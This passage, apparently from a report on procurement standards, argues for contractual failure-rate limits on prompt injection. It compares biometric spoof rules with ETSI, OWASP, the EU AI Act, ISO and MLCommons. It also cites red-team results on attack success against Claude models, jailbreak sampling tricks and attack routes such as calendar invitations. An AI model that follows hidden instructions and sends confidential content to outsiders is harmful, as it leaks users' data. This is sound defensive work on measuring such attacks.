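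Unlike the rule for false accepts, the rule for these counts makes no allowance for luck. Ten successes in 150 independent tries would give an 80 percent upper confidence bound of about 9 percent, so the product would fail the 7 percent limit under the false-accept rule. To pass, it could accept no more than seven fakes. The supplier also receives the recipes and materials well before the test, which makes it easier to tune the product to those fakes.

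Attackers can also bypass the camera and feed a fake video straight into the software. FIDO sets no rate for these injection attacks. Instead, the supplier of a face identity check must document its protections, and the laboratory checks the documentation.

A per-attempt limit means little without a cap on attempts. FIDO allows five transactions for a face identity check, where a transaction runs until the product accepts or rejects the person and may include several tries at capturing a picture. If each transaction were independent, a spoof that works 7 percent of the time would succeed within five about 30 percent of the time. FIDO also accounts for readers that accept any of several enrolled fingers, since each extra finger gives a stranger another chance to match:

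combined false accept rate = 1 − (1 − f)^B

Here f is the rate for one finger and B is the number of fingers. The combined rate may not exceed 1 in 10,000, so a supplier that has shown a rate of 1 in 50,000 for one finger can allow five fingers.

### NIST's limits

NIST finalized SP 800-63-4, the fourth revision of its digital identity guidelines, in 2025. The guidelines treat logging in separately from identity proofing, in which people first show who they are, for example to open an account.

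| Measure | Logging in | Identity proofing |
|---|---|---|
| False match (a stranger matches) | 1 in 10,000 or better, for every demographic group | 1 in 10,000 or better |
| False non-match (the right person does not) | Under 5%, recommended | 1% or better |
| Accepted spoofs | Under 7%, recommended | Under 7% for remote checks |

NIST's *Identity Proofing Requirements* allows the error rate for any demographic group to be up to 25 percent higher than the overall rate. A group's false match rate could therefore be 1.25 in 10,000, which is higher than the rule for logging in allows. The limits are much looser for software that examines photographed identity documents, which may wrongly accept up to 10 percent of fraudulent documents and wrongly reject up to 10 percent of genuine ones.

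For biometric login, NIST allows five consecutive failures, or ten if the product has spoof detection that meets its requirements. After that, the system must wait at least 30 seconds before each try, and it must turn off biometric login after 50 failures, or 100 with spoof detection. A spoof that works 7 percent of the time would succeed within ten independent tries about half the time. NIST can tolerate this because it permits biometrics only with a physical authenticator, such as the user's phone, which the attacker would also need.

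These limits seem to be based more on what products can achieve than on how much fraud is tolerable. When a draft tightened the false match limit from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, Biometric Update's *Biometric authentication accuracy bar rises, assurance levels evolve in NIST guidance* (2023) reported that the change reflected better technology and brought NIST closer to FIDO. FIDO has also changed its spoof limits. In 2018, most kinds of spoof had to stay under 20 percent and every kind under 50 percent. FIDO changed the limit to 7 percent in 2020 and introduced the two levels of 15 and 7 percent in 2021.

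### The demand for zero

Companies and specialists who commented on the drafts objected to NIST's spoof limit. The 2017 edition had recommended that products stop at least 90 percent of each kind of spoof. One commenter called that far too weak and suggested letting through at most 0.1 percent, measured over at least 1,000 tests. Even if no spoof succeeded in 1,000 tests, the upper bound on the success rate would be 0.16 percent at 80 percent confidence, so 1,000 tests are too few to show that a product meets the proposed limit.

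The 2024 draft moved the other way, to 15 percent. FaceTec's *NIST 800-63-4.2pd*, a formal comment on the draft, called this limit "effectively meaningless" and asked for 0.0. FaceTec argued that an attacker who finds a spoof that works will keep using it, so the share of attacks that succeed will climb far above 15 percent. A limit of zero would suit FaceTec commercially, since it sells face checks designed to detect spoofs. It offers hackers up to $600,000 to beat them and claims to have withstood more than 150,000 attacks in that programme.

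FIDO's separate limit for each kind of spoof partly answers the argument, because an attacker who switches to the best kind still faces that kind's limit. But fakes of the same kind can differ. Suppose testers try gelatine fakes of 15 subjects' fingers ten times each, and the product accepts 10 of the 150 tries. Every fake might work occasionally, or one subject's fake might work all ten times and the other 14 never. Both results pass at 7 percent, but in the second case the product gives that subject no protection against this kind of fake. A limit on the worst result for any one fake would help, though ten tries per fake would measure that result only roughly.

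Requiring a spoof rate of zero is a poor remedy. A laboratory can test whether a product stops every spoof it tries, but 150 tries without a success still leave an upper bound of about 1.1 percent for each kind of spoof, and no test can confirm that the true rate is zero. A supplier could also get close to zero by making the product so strict that it rejects many real users. The 2023 edition of the international standard for spoof testing adds a measure that combines accepted spoofs with rejected genuine users, according to Biometric Update's *ID R&D breaks down new biometric spoof evaluation metric RIAPAR*. This measure discourages that evasion, just as requiring a minimum number of completed tasks does for an AI agent.

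NIST settled on 7 percent. It also required spoof detection for face login, as FaceTec had asked. The draft had only recommended it.

### What carries over to a language model

The biometric clauses give the mail company a good pattern. They define what counts as one attempt, limit both kinds of error, describe the attackers, set the size of the test and the rule for passing it, and cap the number of tries. The company can't use the same numbers, though. If the assistant followed hidden instructions 7 percent of the time, the company's 20,000 malicious messages would cause 1,400 wrongful sends a year. The recipient check would miss 70 of them, and the company tolerates only one every ten years.

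FIDO's list of attacks is harder to adapt to prompt injection. FIDO can name 14 kinds of spoof because each requires a physical object or a screen, and laboratories know most of the ways to make one. It still expects to revise its levels as knowledge of the attacks spreads, and it already assigns Level A to videos that cheap deepfake tools can make from a single photo. Hidden instructions can take any form that language allows, and a new kind may require only a new idea. A contract with a fixed list of prompt injections could therefore be out of date before the supplier delivered the product.

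Attacks on a language model are also much easier to copy. A fake finger works against one person, and the attacker also needs that person's device to log in. An email containing a successful prompt injection can go to all 10,000 employees within a minute, and to other companies that use the same assistant. This makes FaceTec's point about reuse more serious for prompt injection than for face recognition.

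Test results can also become outdated when a component is updated. FIDO's laboratories test a specific product with its threshold fixed and any learning from its user switched off. The supplier of a hosted language model, however, may replace it several times a year, and results for the old model are weak evidence about the new one. NIST partly addresses this problem for biometric services by requiring periodic independent testing of their algorithms and recommending that the services run their own tests in step with the supplier's updates.

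NIST's treatment of forged media, including deepfakes, is probably the most useful precedent for the mail company, because these attacks also change quickly. The service must test its detection software on available forgeries, record which kinds it used and how often each got through, and give the results to organisations that rely on the service if they ask. NIST sets no maximum miss rate. Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision* reported in 2026 that the Kantara Initiative, which certifies identity services, had published criteria for most of the revision, whose new requirements include detecting injected media. The mail company could ask its supplier for the same record after every model update. It would still need to set a maximum miss rate, because a supplier that disclosed a very high one would have met the disclosure requirement.

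## What AI security standards ask for in 2026

Biometric standards limit how often a fingerprint reader may accept a stranger, but AI security standards set almost no comparable limits. Most list steps that a firm must take, and a few require it to measure something, but the firm usually decides how much failure is acceptable. The main exception is a grading scheme for chatbots, which covers harmful answers but not instructions hidden in an email.

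### ETSI's duty to withstand attacks

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025) is a European Standard. National standards organisations had until 30 September 2026 to endorse it and withdraw any conflicting standards. Its 13 principles cover an AI system from design to disposal. It uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. Most of the duties fall on developers, who create or adapt the system, and on system operators, who deploy it. In the running example, the assistant's supplier is the developer and the mail company is the operator.

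ETSI's standard requires that the system be designed and implemented "to withstand adversarial AI attacks, unexpected inputs and AI system failure". It defines an adversarial attack broadly enough to include prompt injection, so no current language model could meet the requirement if it were read literally, as an absolute. ETSI can't mean it literally, because it writes in a later provision that "a higher level of risk will remain" in AI systems even after a firm has applied controls.

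The operator decides how much of that risk to accept. It must weigh cost and other considerations to choose controls "in line with their corporate risk tolerance". The mail company tolerates one leaked file every ten years, but a competitor that tolerated one a week could apply the same provision. Both companies would have to document their security risks and how they plan to reduce them, but they wouldn't have to express their tolerance as a number.

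The testing provisions don't give a number either. Developers must test everything they release as part of a security assessment, and operators must test again before deployment. ETSI doesn't say which attacks to use, how many to try or how many may succeed. A developer could try ten attacks, see all ten succeed, release the product anyway and still have met the duty to test. It would struggle to claim that the product withstands attacks, but so would a developer that saw one attack in ten thousand succeed, and the standard sets no threshold that separates the two.

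Several provisions that would help a buyer are only recommendations. Developers should share their test findings with operators, both should use independent testers, and developers should retest after a major update. A more useful provision requires a developer that can't resolve a threat to tell the operator, who must then tell the users. Prompt injection is such a threat, and ETSI recommends that the warning describe the risk and its potential impact in detail. The mail company could reasonably ask its supplier to include a measured attack success rate in that warning.

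ETSI refers readers to a companion specification, TS 104 216, for guidance on evaluating a system against these provisions. However, it lists the companion among documents that are "not required for conformance". Any pass mark in TS 104 216 could guide an evaluator, but a firm could comply with EN 304 223 without adopting it.

### OWASP's testable requirements

OWASP, a non-profit community best known for its lists of common web vulnerabilities, tries to be more concrete. Its *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)* lists 191 requirements in 12 chapters, and each requirement is meant to be something a tester can verify. Version 1.0 came out on 24 June 2026, according to Xygeni's *OWASP Global AppSec EU 2026 Vienna* (2026).

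Each requirement belongs to one of three levels. Every AI system should meet level 1, level 2 is for systems that handle sensitive data or make consequential decisions, and level 3 is for critical infrastructure and other targets of sophisticated attacks. The mail assistant reads confidential files, so it needs at least level 2. Moving up a level only adds controls, whereas in FIDO's biometric scheme it lowers the permitted failure rate.

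The released text has this requirement for the credentials an AI agent uses to identify itself to other systems: "Verify that agent identity credentials rotate on a defined schedule." A tester can check that a schedule exists and that the firm follows it. But the requirement omits the important number, the maximum time between rotations, so a firm that replaced its credentials once every ten years would pass.

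The same difficulty affects the controls against prompt injection. In *OWASP AISVS 1.0*, Beard, a security consultant, describes requirements to screen the responses of certain external tools for hidden instructions before the model reads them, and to get human approval for high-impact actions. Beard concludes that AI security is becoming measurable, but this is true only of whether a control exists, not of how well it works. PIGuard is also a screen, and it missed 28 percent of rewritten attacks in the AutoDojo test.

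OWASP came closer to addressing failure rates in a March 2026 draft of its chapter on adversarial attacks. The draft survives in a partly Japanese edition titled *C11 敵対的堅牢性と攻撃耐性 (Adversarial Robustness & Attack Resistance)*. The standard had 14 chapters at the time, so the released wording may differ, but the draft shows several ways to ask for a measurement without setting a limit.

| Draft clause | Level | What the firm measures | What the clause leaves open |
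|---|---|---|---|
| 11.1.3 | 2 | Rate of harmful content | The size of increase that raises a flag |
| 11.2.4 | 3 | Robustness against attacks designed to beat the product's own defences | The starting level, and how large a loss counts as "measurable" |
| 11.3.3 | 3 | Accuracy of attacks that guess whether a record was in the training data | How far above random guessing is "meaningfully" above it |
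| 11.6.2 | 2 | How often a detector flags harmless inputs | The acceptable rate |
| 11.10.2 | 2 | How often a security classifier misses attacks in each subgroup of inputs | How far a subgroup may differ from the overall rate |

Clauses 11.1.3 and 11.2.4 compare a product with its own earlier versions. This would catch a new model that is worse than the last one, but a product that was poor from the start could stay poor. Clause 11.2.4 also gives firms a reason to test less, because its criterion is "no measurable robustness loss" and a small test is less likely to detect a loss. Suppose an update raises the success rate of attacks from 5 to 8 percent. With 100 attacks on each version, the tester would expect about five successes before the update and eight after it, a difference that could easily be luck. With 10,000 attacks on each, the expected figures would be about 500 and 800, a difference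 too large to plausibly be luck.

Clause 11.3.3 comes closest to setting a limit, because random guessing has a known accuracy. If half of the test records were in the training data, random guessing is right half the time. An attack that is right 51 percent of the time probably doesn't "meaningfully" exceed this, and one that is right 80 percent of the time does, but a supplier and a buyer could disagree about 55 percent.

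The measurement in clause 11.6.2 covers only false rejects, so a detector that never raised an alarm would score perfectly. The draft also requires firms to log the detector's effectiveness, but only at level 3, so a level 2 buyer like the mail company would have to ask for the miss rate separately.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, contains most of the parts of a rate-based requirement, spread over three articles. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. These systems must resist outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance, including with inputs designed to cause mistakes. Article 9 requires providers to test the systems against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined beforehand. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to state the level of accuracy, robustness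 and cybersecurity against which the provider tested the system.

A provider therefore has to choose thresholds, test against them and disclose the level it tested. The Act only requires the thresholds to suit the system's intended purpose, so the provider is the first to judge what threshold is low enough. It also doesn't require the stated level of cybersecurity to be a failure rate. Article 15 directs the European Commission to encourage benchmarks and methods for measuring accuracy and robustness, which suggests that the legislators didn't think adequate ones existed yet.

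These articles cover only the uses that the Act classes as high-risk. Scoring job applications is one of them, so the provider of the recruiter's model has to consider attacks such as a hidden line in a CV. A general mail assistant probably isn't covered, unless the company uses it for something on the Act's list.

The Act originally applied these duties to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay in its Digital Omnibus package because the supporting standards were late. Under the proposal, the duties would apply by 2 December 2027 at the latest for listed uses such as recruitment, and by 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. AESIA, Spain's supervisory agency for AI, wrote its guide to conformity assessment while the standards and the Omnibus awaited approval, and planned to update it afterwards. A buyer that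 relies on Article 15 should check the amended dates before signing.

Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing prEN 18282, the cybersecurity standard for Article 15 of the AI Act. OWASP's *AI Exchange*, a security guide that helped shape it, still describes it as a draft. Once the Commission has published a harmonised standard's reference, providers that follow the standard are presumed to comply with the parts of the Act it covers, so a failure rate in prEN 18282 would influence the whole market. In its request to the two bodies, the Commission asks for technical and organisational solutions that make systems resilient, but doesn't specify a failure rate.

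### NIST and ISO

In the United States, NIST is adapting SP 800-53, its general catalogue of security controls, to AI. In August 2025 it proposed a series of overlays, each of which selects and adjusts the controls that suit one kind of system. The proposed overlays cover uses that include language-model assistants and AI agents.

Many controls in SP 800-53 contain blanks, which would work well for failure rates. The control on failed logins, for example, requires a limit on consecutive failures within a period of time, and the organisation fills in both numbers. An overlay can fill in a blank for everyone or leave it to each organisation. A control for the mail assistant could cap the share of attempts in which it follows hidden instructions, with the cap left blank. NIST wouldn't have to find one rate for every use, but each organisation would have to write one down to claim compliance.

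NIST's work on evaluation shows why a blank might be hard to fill. In January 2025 its AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, described tests of an agent that ran on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest attack already available in the AgentDojo test succeeded 11 percent of the time. The strongest new attack that testers developed for that model succeeded 81 percent of the time. A supplier could truthfully have reported either figure for the same agent.

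NIST AI 800-2, a draft guide from January 2026, covers automated benchmark tests of language models and recommends practices for deciding what a test should measure, running it and reporting the results. These practices would make two suppliers' figures easier to compare, but the guide doesn't set a pass mark. To describe attacks on machine learning, a buyer can use the taxonomy and definitions in NIST (2025).

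ISO/IEC 42001 (2023), an international standard for managing AI, also leaves the acceptable failure rate to the firm. To be certified, a firm must set criteria that separate acceptable from unacceptable AI risks, then assess its systems against them. An auditor can check that the criteria exist and that the firm applies them. A certificate therefore shows that the firm has a process for deciding which risks to accept, but it doesn't show that the firm's assistant rarely fails. ISO/IEC 27090 covers security threats to AI more directly, but it offers guidance rather than requirements.

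### Grades based on rates

AILuminate, a benchmark that the industry consortium MLCommons launched in December 2024, grades chatbots by how often they fail. Testers send a chatbot 12,000 prompts that its developer hasn't seen, covering 12 kinds of hazard such as violent crime and hate speech. They use a group of language models to check whether each response breaks the benchmark's rules. The chatbot's grade depends on the share of responses that break the rules, usually in comparison with a reference rate from openly available models.

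| Grade | Violating responses |
|---|---|
| Excellent | Under 0.1% |
| Very Good | Less than half the reference rate |
| Good | Between half and 1.5 times the reference rate |
| Fair | Between 1.5 and 3 times the reference rate |
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference rate |

Only the top grade has a fixed limit. The others compare a chatbot with its peers, which helps a buyer choose a product but not work out expected harm. If the reference rate were 2 percent, chatbots with violation rates of 1 percent and 3 percent would both be graded Good, although the second fails three times as often.

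The benchmark also measures a different kind of failure, because its harmful requests come from the user rather than from an outsider's email. MLCommons has since released an early jailbreak benchmark, which measures how much worse a model does when prompts are written to get around its rules, but those prompts also come from the user.

Even if the mail company could buy an assistant that met the 0.1 percent limit for prompt injection, the 20,000 malicious messages would cause 20 wrongful sends a year, and the recipient check would miss one of them. That is still ten times what the company tolerates. A limit that MLCommons regards as excellent for a chatbot's answers would be too high for an agent that can send files.

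| Standard | Status | What it requires | Who sets the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Published December 2025 | Withstand attacks, test before release and deployment | The operator, through its risk tolerance |
| OWASP AISVS 1.0 | Released June 2026 | Controls that a tester can verify, at three levels | Often the implementer |
| EU AI Act, Articles 9, 13 and 15 | Adopted 2024, with a delay proposed for high-risk systems | Appropriate security, tests against thresholds, disclosure of the level tested | The provider, unless a harmonised standard does |
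| NIST AI overlays | Proposed August 2025 | Controls adapted from SP 800-53 | The overlay or the organisation, where a control has a blank |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Published 2023 | A process for managing AI risk | The organisation |
| MLCommons AILuminate | Launched December 2024, voluntary | Nothing; it grades chatbots | MLCommons, partly relative to other models |

### Reasons for leaving the number out

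Standards writers have a good reason not to set one failure rate for every AI system. EN 304 223 applies to any deployed AI system, from a tool that suggests film titles to an agent that can pay invoices, and a rate strict enough for the agent would be far too strict for the film tool. But OWASP could attach different limits to its three levels, or ETSI could require every operator to state its tolerance as a rate. The login control in SP 800-53 already requires a number and lets each organization choose it.

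Measurement is a more serious problem. Changing the attacks can move the result from 11 to 81 percent, so a limit of, say, 5 percent means little unless the standard also specifies how to test. A supplier under commercial pressure would choose the weakest attacks the wording allowed, and the buyer might be worse off than with no limit, because the product would now be certified as meeting it. Testers have no agreed set of prompt injections like the one they have for fake fingers. A standard could still require suppliers to disclose the rate they measured and the attacks they used, as NIST does for forged media, so that buyers could at least see when the attacks were weak.

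AI also changes faster than standards do. ETSI published the text behind EN 304 223 as a technical specification in April 2025. It became a European Standard that December, and the deadline for national endorsement came nine months later. The standard still cites the 2023 edition of NIST's taxonomy of attacks, although NIST had published a new edition in 2025. A failure rate fixed on that timetable could be unattainable against new attacks or, if models improved quickly, too lax to protect anyone. ETSI (2026) has responded to the wider problem with a specification for automated, continuing assessment. Standards bodies can also put limits in a separate document that is easier to revise, and FIDO's changes to its spoof limits show that revision is practical.

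The lack of a failure-rate requirement mostly hurts buyers. For example, two suppliers could each offer the mail company an assistant after testing it, documenting the risks and warning customers about prompt injection, as EN 304 223 requires. If one assistant follows hidden instructions in 0.1 percent of attempts and the other in 5 percent, the first would leak one file a year and the second 50, given the company's traffic and its recipient check. Both suppliers could still advertise that they comply with the standard, and neither would have to publish its assistant's failure rate.

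For now, standards should probably not set a universal failure rate for prompt injection, because nobody could say what passing meant. The case against requiring each firm to state its own rate is much weaker, because the firm has to decide how much risk to accept anyway, and a written number lets customers challenge that decision.

The mail company can get this through its contract. OWASP suggests citing individual requirements when assessing vendors, and including the version number because identifiers may change. The company could cite v1.0-C9.4.3 for the agent's credentials and set the schedule at every 90 days. For hidden instructions, it can adopt ETSI's duties to test and to warn about unresolved threats, but it will have to write its own limit, define a failure, and specify which attacks the limit covers.

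## Defining the failure, the unit and the attacker

The mail company's first draft of its clause on hidden instructions might read:

*The assistant shall resist prompt injection.*

Nobody could test this clause. If the assistant followed one hidden instruction in ten, the supplier could say that it resisted the other nine, while the company could call the first one it followed a breach. To prevent this dispute, the clause has to define the event that counts as a failure, the system it applies to, the unit for counting attempts and the attackers it covers. It also needs the limit p0, the confidence that a test must reach, and a response to a breach. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument in *Comparison requires valid measurement*: readers can't tell what a published attack success rate estimates until the researchers specify what counts as success, what the attackers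 want and the conditions they work under.

### The event

Suppose a message tells the assistant to send a confidential file to a stranger. The assistant might mention the instruction in its summary, open the file, or try to send it, and the attempt might succeed. Each of these events has its own rate. A supplier would prefer to count only the files that are sent. A cautious buyer might count every mention, including a useful warning that the message looks suspicious.

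A loose definition of failure can badly distort the measured failure rate. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined 160 supposedly harmful requests that Chu and colleagues had used to compare jailbreak prompts. Even without a jailbreak, models were counted as failing on 31 to 52 percent of the requests, depending on the model. But one request asked for tips on using adult dating apps, which few if any providers prohibit. Of the ten requests about political activities, only one clearly broke OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. Some of the measured failures were therefore answers to legitimate questions.

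The mail company cares about disclosure, so it can define a failure as an attempt by the assistant to send confidential content to an outsider whom the user did not choose. "Content" is safer than "file" because a hidden instruction could cause the assistant to paste the text into a reply, or to translate it first. Zhao suggests grading failures by severity and limiting those above a chosen grade, so the company could cover minor failures, such as wrongly forwarding a canteen menu, in a looser clause. Zhao also asks whether independent assessors would interpret the same outcomes in the same way. The company can check this easily by giving two testers the same hundred logs and comparing their failure counts.

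### The boundary and the version

The company's recipient check stops 95 percent of wrongful sends. If an assistant issues a wrongful send on 2 percent of attempts, its failure rate is 2 percent before the check and 0.1 percent after it. The supplier's clause should use the rate before the check. Otherwise the company might count the check twice, once in the supplier's figure and again when it calculates how many files leak.

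The unit should include the safeguards that come with the product if the company will run them. The technology news site VentureBeat reported that in a coding environment, an attacker that adapted to Anthropic's 2026 model Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded on 7.03 percent of single attempts without safeguards and 2.09 percent with them. A salesperson could quote the lower figure to a customer whose setup leaves the safeguards out, even though it would not apply to that setup.

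Littlewood and colleagues wanted a much wider boundary than reliability engineers normally draw, because an attacker can also bribe an employee or plant a secret function before the product is delivered. The company needs protection against both, but a failure rate per message can't describe a bribe. The clause should explicitly exclude these attacks and leave them to other requirements.

The clause must also identify the version. For Zhao, that means the model, its standing instructions, its sampling settings, the material it retrieves, its filters, its permissions and how the service routes requests. A change to any of them can change the failure rate. The scoring rules and the grader need their own version numbers, since a stricter grader would raise the measured rate even if the assistant stayed the same.

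### The unit

A failure rate per hour would mostly measure how often attackers target the company. As Littlewood and colleagues point out, a system that nobody attacks can run indefinitely without a breach. A rate per attacker is hard to check because one person can write from many addresses, and a rate per session depends on how many messages the assistant reads in that session.

Comparing figures with different units can be meaningless. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, Huang and colleagues reported that their attack on a Llama 2 model succeeded for 89 percent of harmful requests, against 31 percent for an older method. The new attack drew 392 responses to each request and picked the most promising, while the older method got one. A request that works in 1 percent of draws has about a 98 percent chance of working at least once in 392. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent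 a smaller Llama 2 model unaltered requests 50 times each, with its randomness turned up. At least one response broke the rules for 83 percent of the requests, close to the 88 percent that Chu and colleagues had reported for the best of 17 jailbreaks, although the two groups used different graders.

For the mail assistant, the most practical unit is one reading of one message that carries hidden instructions. If the assistant reads the message for a morning summary and again during a search, the model generates a new answer and the attacker gets a second attempt. The company's figure of 20,000 attempts a year assumes one reading per message, so the company would have to raise it if repeat readings were common. Messages that the assistant never opens don't count, because including them would make the assistant look safer than it is. Anthropic used a similar rule for its browser agent, reporting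 successes as a percentage of the attacks that the model encountered.

The clause can now read:

*Each time the assistant, version 4.2 with the supplier's standard safeguards, reads a message that carries hidden instructions, the probability that it tries to send confidential content to an outsider whom the user did not choose shall not exceed p0.*

### Rating the attacker

This wording still treats a line copied from a website and a text tuned for weeks as the same threat. Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022) has a points system for telling such attacks apart. Evaluators score what an attack requires on five factors and add up the points:

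| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Time to find and carry out the attack | 0 for up to a day, 1 for a week, 2 for two weeks, 4 for a month, rising to 19 for more than six months |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, experts in several fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
| Access to the product | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
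| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, custom-made 7, several custom-made kinds 9 |

An attack rated at 9 points or fewer requires Basic attack potential. The higher bands are Enhanced-Basic (10 to 13), Moderate (14 to 19), High (20 to 24) and Beyond High (25 or more).

The methodology's worked example is a terminal protected by a numeric passcode of at least four digits, with no repeated digits and no runs such as 3456. That leaves 5,026 four-digit passcodes. The terminal allows 60 guesses an hour, so an attacker needs about 42 hours on average. A layman with no special equipment or knowledge could guess the passcode within days, and the attack scores 1 point.

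Prompt injection also scores low. The scores below are illustrative and are based on the assumption that the second and third attackers practise on a private subscription, where the company can't detect them.

| Attacker | Time | Expertise | Knowledge | Access | Equipment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies a published attack | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tunes a text for two weeks with a purpose-built program | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 9 |
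| Does the same with the supplier's restricted design documents | 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 12 |

The first two attackers fall into the same band, although only the tuned attacks got past the PIGuard filter in the AutoDojo test. The second attacker's total would also fall from 9 to 5 as soon as somebody published the tuning program, because the program would then count as standard equipment. A band name is therefore too coarse for this clause. It is more useful to specify the level of each factor separately, which Common Criteria allow.

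They also warn that the point values are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for a particular technology. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, has done this for one class of product in *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025). The document has its own table of factors, which lists access to samples of the device separately from the window of opportunity.

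The larger problem is the pass rule, which fails a product that claims to resist attackers of High potential if an attack worth 21 points breaks it. A language model would probably fail at every level, because some low-scoring attack will occasionally work. The basic points model also leaves out attacks that rely on unlikely chance events. The mail company can use the description of the attacker but replace the pass rule with p0, so that attackers of the stated kind may succeed, but only at a limited rate.

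### Effort in place of time

Reliability engineers often ask how long a system will run before it fails. Littlewood and colleagues proposed asking how much effort an attacker must spend before a breach. Effort can include money, time, skill and practice on another copy of the system. It also covers attacks with no real duration, such as a bribe, whose chance of success depends on its size. If E is the effort needed for the next breach, then

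R(e) = P(E > e)

is the probability that the system withstands an attacker who spends e. If R(40 hours) is 0.9, nine in ten attackers who each spend 40 hours get nowhere.

To predict breaches per year, the owner also needs to know how much effort attackers will spend in a year. Littlewood and colleagues kept this separate from the system's ability to resist a given effort, because attackers' effort depends on the environment, whereas resistance is closer to a property of the system. The mail company needs the same separation because a supplier can be held responsible for p0 but has no control over how many attackers write to the company.

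The simplest model assumes that attackers work independently and that every unit of effort has the same small chance of success. The probability of no breach is exp(−λS), where S is the attackers' total effort and λ is the breach rate per unit of effort. In this model, a thousand people who each spend an hour are as dangerous as one person who spends a thousand hours. Littlewood and colleagues called the assumption naive, and it looks wrong for prompt injection. A thousand people might paste in the same published text, while one attacker could use each result to improve the next attempt.

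Effort is also hard to measure. An attacker who has ruled out half the possible passwords hasn't breached the system, but could sell that information. In 1995, Littlewood and colleagues followed up the proposal with two experiments on the problems of measuring attackers' effort and reward. Automated attackers have since made part of this measurement easier, because a tester can count a program's attempts and add up its computing costs. But the same budget pays for a stronger attack whenever the attacking models improve, so a clause that specifies a budget should also require the tester to use current attack tools.

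The company could describe its attack profile like this:

*The limit covers attackers who have practical experience of prompt injection and public information about the assistant. They may make up to 10,000 trial runs on a private subscription, using the best attack tools publicly available at the time of the test, and may then send the company up to 100 messages.*

An attacker with stolen design documents would fall outside this profile. The supplier promises nothing about that attacker, so the company has to rely on the recipient check.

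### Limits per kind of attack

One model can have very different failure rates in different settings. In February 2026 figures reported by VentureBeat, prompt injection never succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time, and the breach rate reached 78.6 percent by the 200th attempt. An average across the two settings would not describe the failure rate in either one. By June 2026, Anthropic was reporting results separately for coding, computer use and browser use.

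The later Claude Opus 5 did much better, but its results still depended on the test. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, while 2.0 percent succeeded within 15 attempts in a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan. By the rule of three, the true browser rate could still be as high as about 2.3 percent.

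An average is especially misleading when the attacker can choose the method. Suppose a tester makes 10,000 attempts on the mail assistant, hiding instructions in the body of a message in 9,900 of them and in a calendar invitation in the other 100. Ten of the invitations succeed, and none of the messages do. The average is 0.1 percent, which would mean 20 wrongful sends a year. An attacker who noticed the weakness would send only invitations and succeed 10 percent of the time. If every attacker did so, the company would have 2,000 wrongful sends a year.

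The company should therefore apply p0 separately to each kind of attack that an attacker can easily switch to and a tester can reliably recognise. A good way to separate attacks is by their route into the assistant (message body, attachment, calendar invitation or linked web page) rather than by their wording, which attackers can change endlessly. The FIDO Alliance likewise groups spoofs by how people make them.

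More categories require more testing, since each needs enough attempts to support its own limit. They also make a good product more likely to fail by chance. If it has a 5 percent chance of failing each test, and the tests are independent, it has a 40 percent chance of failing at least one of ten. Four routes are probably manageable for the mail company, but forty would be too many.

Even with a separate limit for each kind of attack, an average can hide whether a few requests nearly always work or many work occasionally. Chouldechova and colleagues changed the randomness settings of Llama 2 models and found that single attempts succeeded about 20 percent of the time at most settings. But at the more random settings, the successes were spread over more of the requests, so many more requests worked at least once in 49 tries.

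### Blocking genuine messages

An assistant that refused to read any mail would meet every limit so far. The clause therefore also needs a limit on false rejects, here the share of genuine messages that the assistant blocks as attacks. That limit must be very low because genuine messages vastly outnumber attacks.

Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), worked through the arithmetic for a small computer network. The network produces a million log records a day, and two intrusions affect ten records each. If I means that a record belongs to an intrusion and A means that the detector raises an alarm, the share of alarms that are real is

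P(I|A) = P(I) × P(A|I) / [P(I) × P(A|I) + P(not I) × P(A|not I)]

Here P(I) is 20 in a million. Even if the detector catches every intrusion, only two thirds of its alarms are real at a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, and only about 2 percent are real at a rate of 1 in 1,000. Missing some intrusions reduces this share much less. At the lower false-alarm rate, 58 percent of alarms are still real if the detector catches only 70 percent of intrusions.

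If the mail assistant wrongly blocked 0.1 percent of the genuine messages among its 50 million a year, it would block about 50,000 of them. Even if it also caught all 20,000 attacks, they would make up fewer than 3 in 10 of the blocked messages:

20,000 / (20,000 + 49,980) = 28.6%

Axelsson argued that people soon stop believing such alarms. No experiments on intrusion detection supported this, so Axelsson relied on studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills, which suggested that most would have lost faith by the time half the alarms were false. Attackers can exploit this distrust, as in the old advice to get past a burglar alarm during working hours, when the guards were used to false alarms.

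How much this matters to the mail company depends on who deals with the blocked messages. If 10,000 employees shared 50,000 wrongly blocked messages a year, each would have five, which most people would tolerate if they could still open the messages themselves. A central security team would face about 190 alarms a day, about 137 of them false, and would probably start to release messages without checking them. If the company wants such a team, it could set the limit at 0.01 percent, which would mean about 5,000 false alarms a year. Four in five alarms would then be real if the assistant caught every attack.

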